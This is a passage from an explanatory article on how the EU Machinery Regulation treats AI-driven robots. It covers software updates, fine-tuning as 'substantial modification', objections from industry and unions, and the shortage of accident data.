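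The approach suits medical software because the task is usually narrow. Developers can test a program that detects strokes on thousands of old brain scans with known diagnoses. A kitchen robot has no such archive, and a change that improves its grip on cups might also improve its grip on a bottle of ammonia. A change plan for a general robot would need to include tests of many skills the update was not supposed to affect.

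The Machinery Regulation contains a weaker version of the idea. Manufacturers must include foreseen software updates in the original risk assessment. An unforeseen change can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and requires significant new protection. Whoever makes that change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it and must carry out a new assessment.

This could apply to customers who fine-tune a robot model on their own data. A restaurant that teaches its robot to carry boiling oil has added a hazard, but the change is legally substantial only if it requires new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. If the existing filter is good enough, the restaurant needs no new assessment. A manufacturer that foresaw "new kitchen skills" could also argue that its plan covered boiling oil. The FDA would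 review such a vague plan before a medical device went on sale, while a robot maker would usually review its own.

### Objections from industry and unions

Manufacturers object mainly to cost and uncertainty. Intertek acknowledges that third-party assessment adds complexity, time and expense, and that the hardest part is proving how a machine behaves when that behaviour can change. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Regulation's recitals, which encourage notified bodies to lower their fees for these companies but do not require it.

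Many industry papers also asked the EU to delay the cybersecurity requirements until they could be aligned with the Cyber Resilience Act. In April 2026 the European Commission replied that it foresaw no delay and was giving priority to a standard that would help manufacturers comply. A manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B". The Commission seems right to keep the date, given how much damage a hijacked fleet of robots could do, but firms could fairly complain if the standard were published after the requirements took effect.

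Physical guards are another source of conflict. France told the same meeting that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk, would allow alternatives where guards are impractical, while the Regulation appears to require physical barriers. A robot that hands meals to people cannot work behind such a barrier.

Trade unionists think that the 2026 amendments favour industry too much. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague of the driver and does not brake. The driver has no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani object to leaving the AI safeguards unsettled until August 2028, and argue that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

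The reply, which EUROGIP also makes, is that the Regulation's essential requirements apply in full in the meantime. From January 2027 the law will prohibit a forklift that runs people over, as it will one with bad brakes. Manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act in the interim. This answers the charge that there will be no law, but not the complaint about the driver, because the Regulation reserves its safety records for national authorities.

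### Missing accident data

Nobody can yet say whether these rules will reduce injuries, because the Regulation does not apply until January and the data for a comparison are poor. The European Commission has hired a contractor to analyse accidents involving high-risk machinery, but the national data were inconsistent and lacked detail. The study also concentrates on accidents at work, because the European database of other injuries had an incompatible structure, so it would not include robot accidents in people's homes.

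Representatives at the April meeting wanted investigators to establish whether the machine caused each accident. For a robot that runs a learned model, investigators would also need to know which version it ran, whether the model was frozen, and whether a safety filter was working. They would need the hours of use too, since injuries will rise with the number of robots even if each robot becomes safer.

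The Commission must publish its first review of the Regulation by 20 July 2028, thirteen days before the deadline for the new AI requirements.
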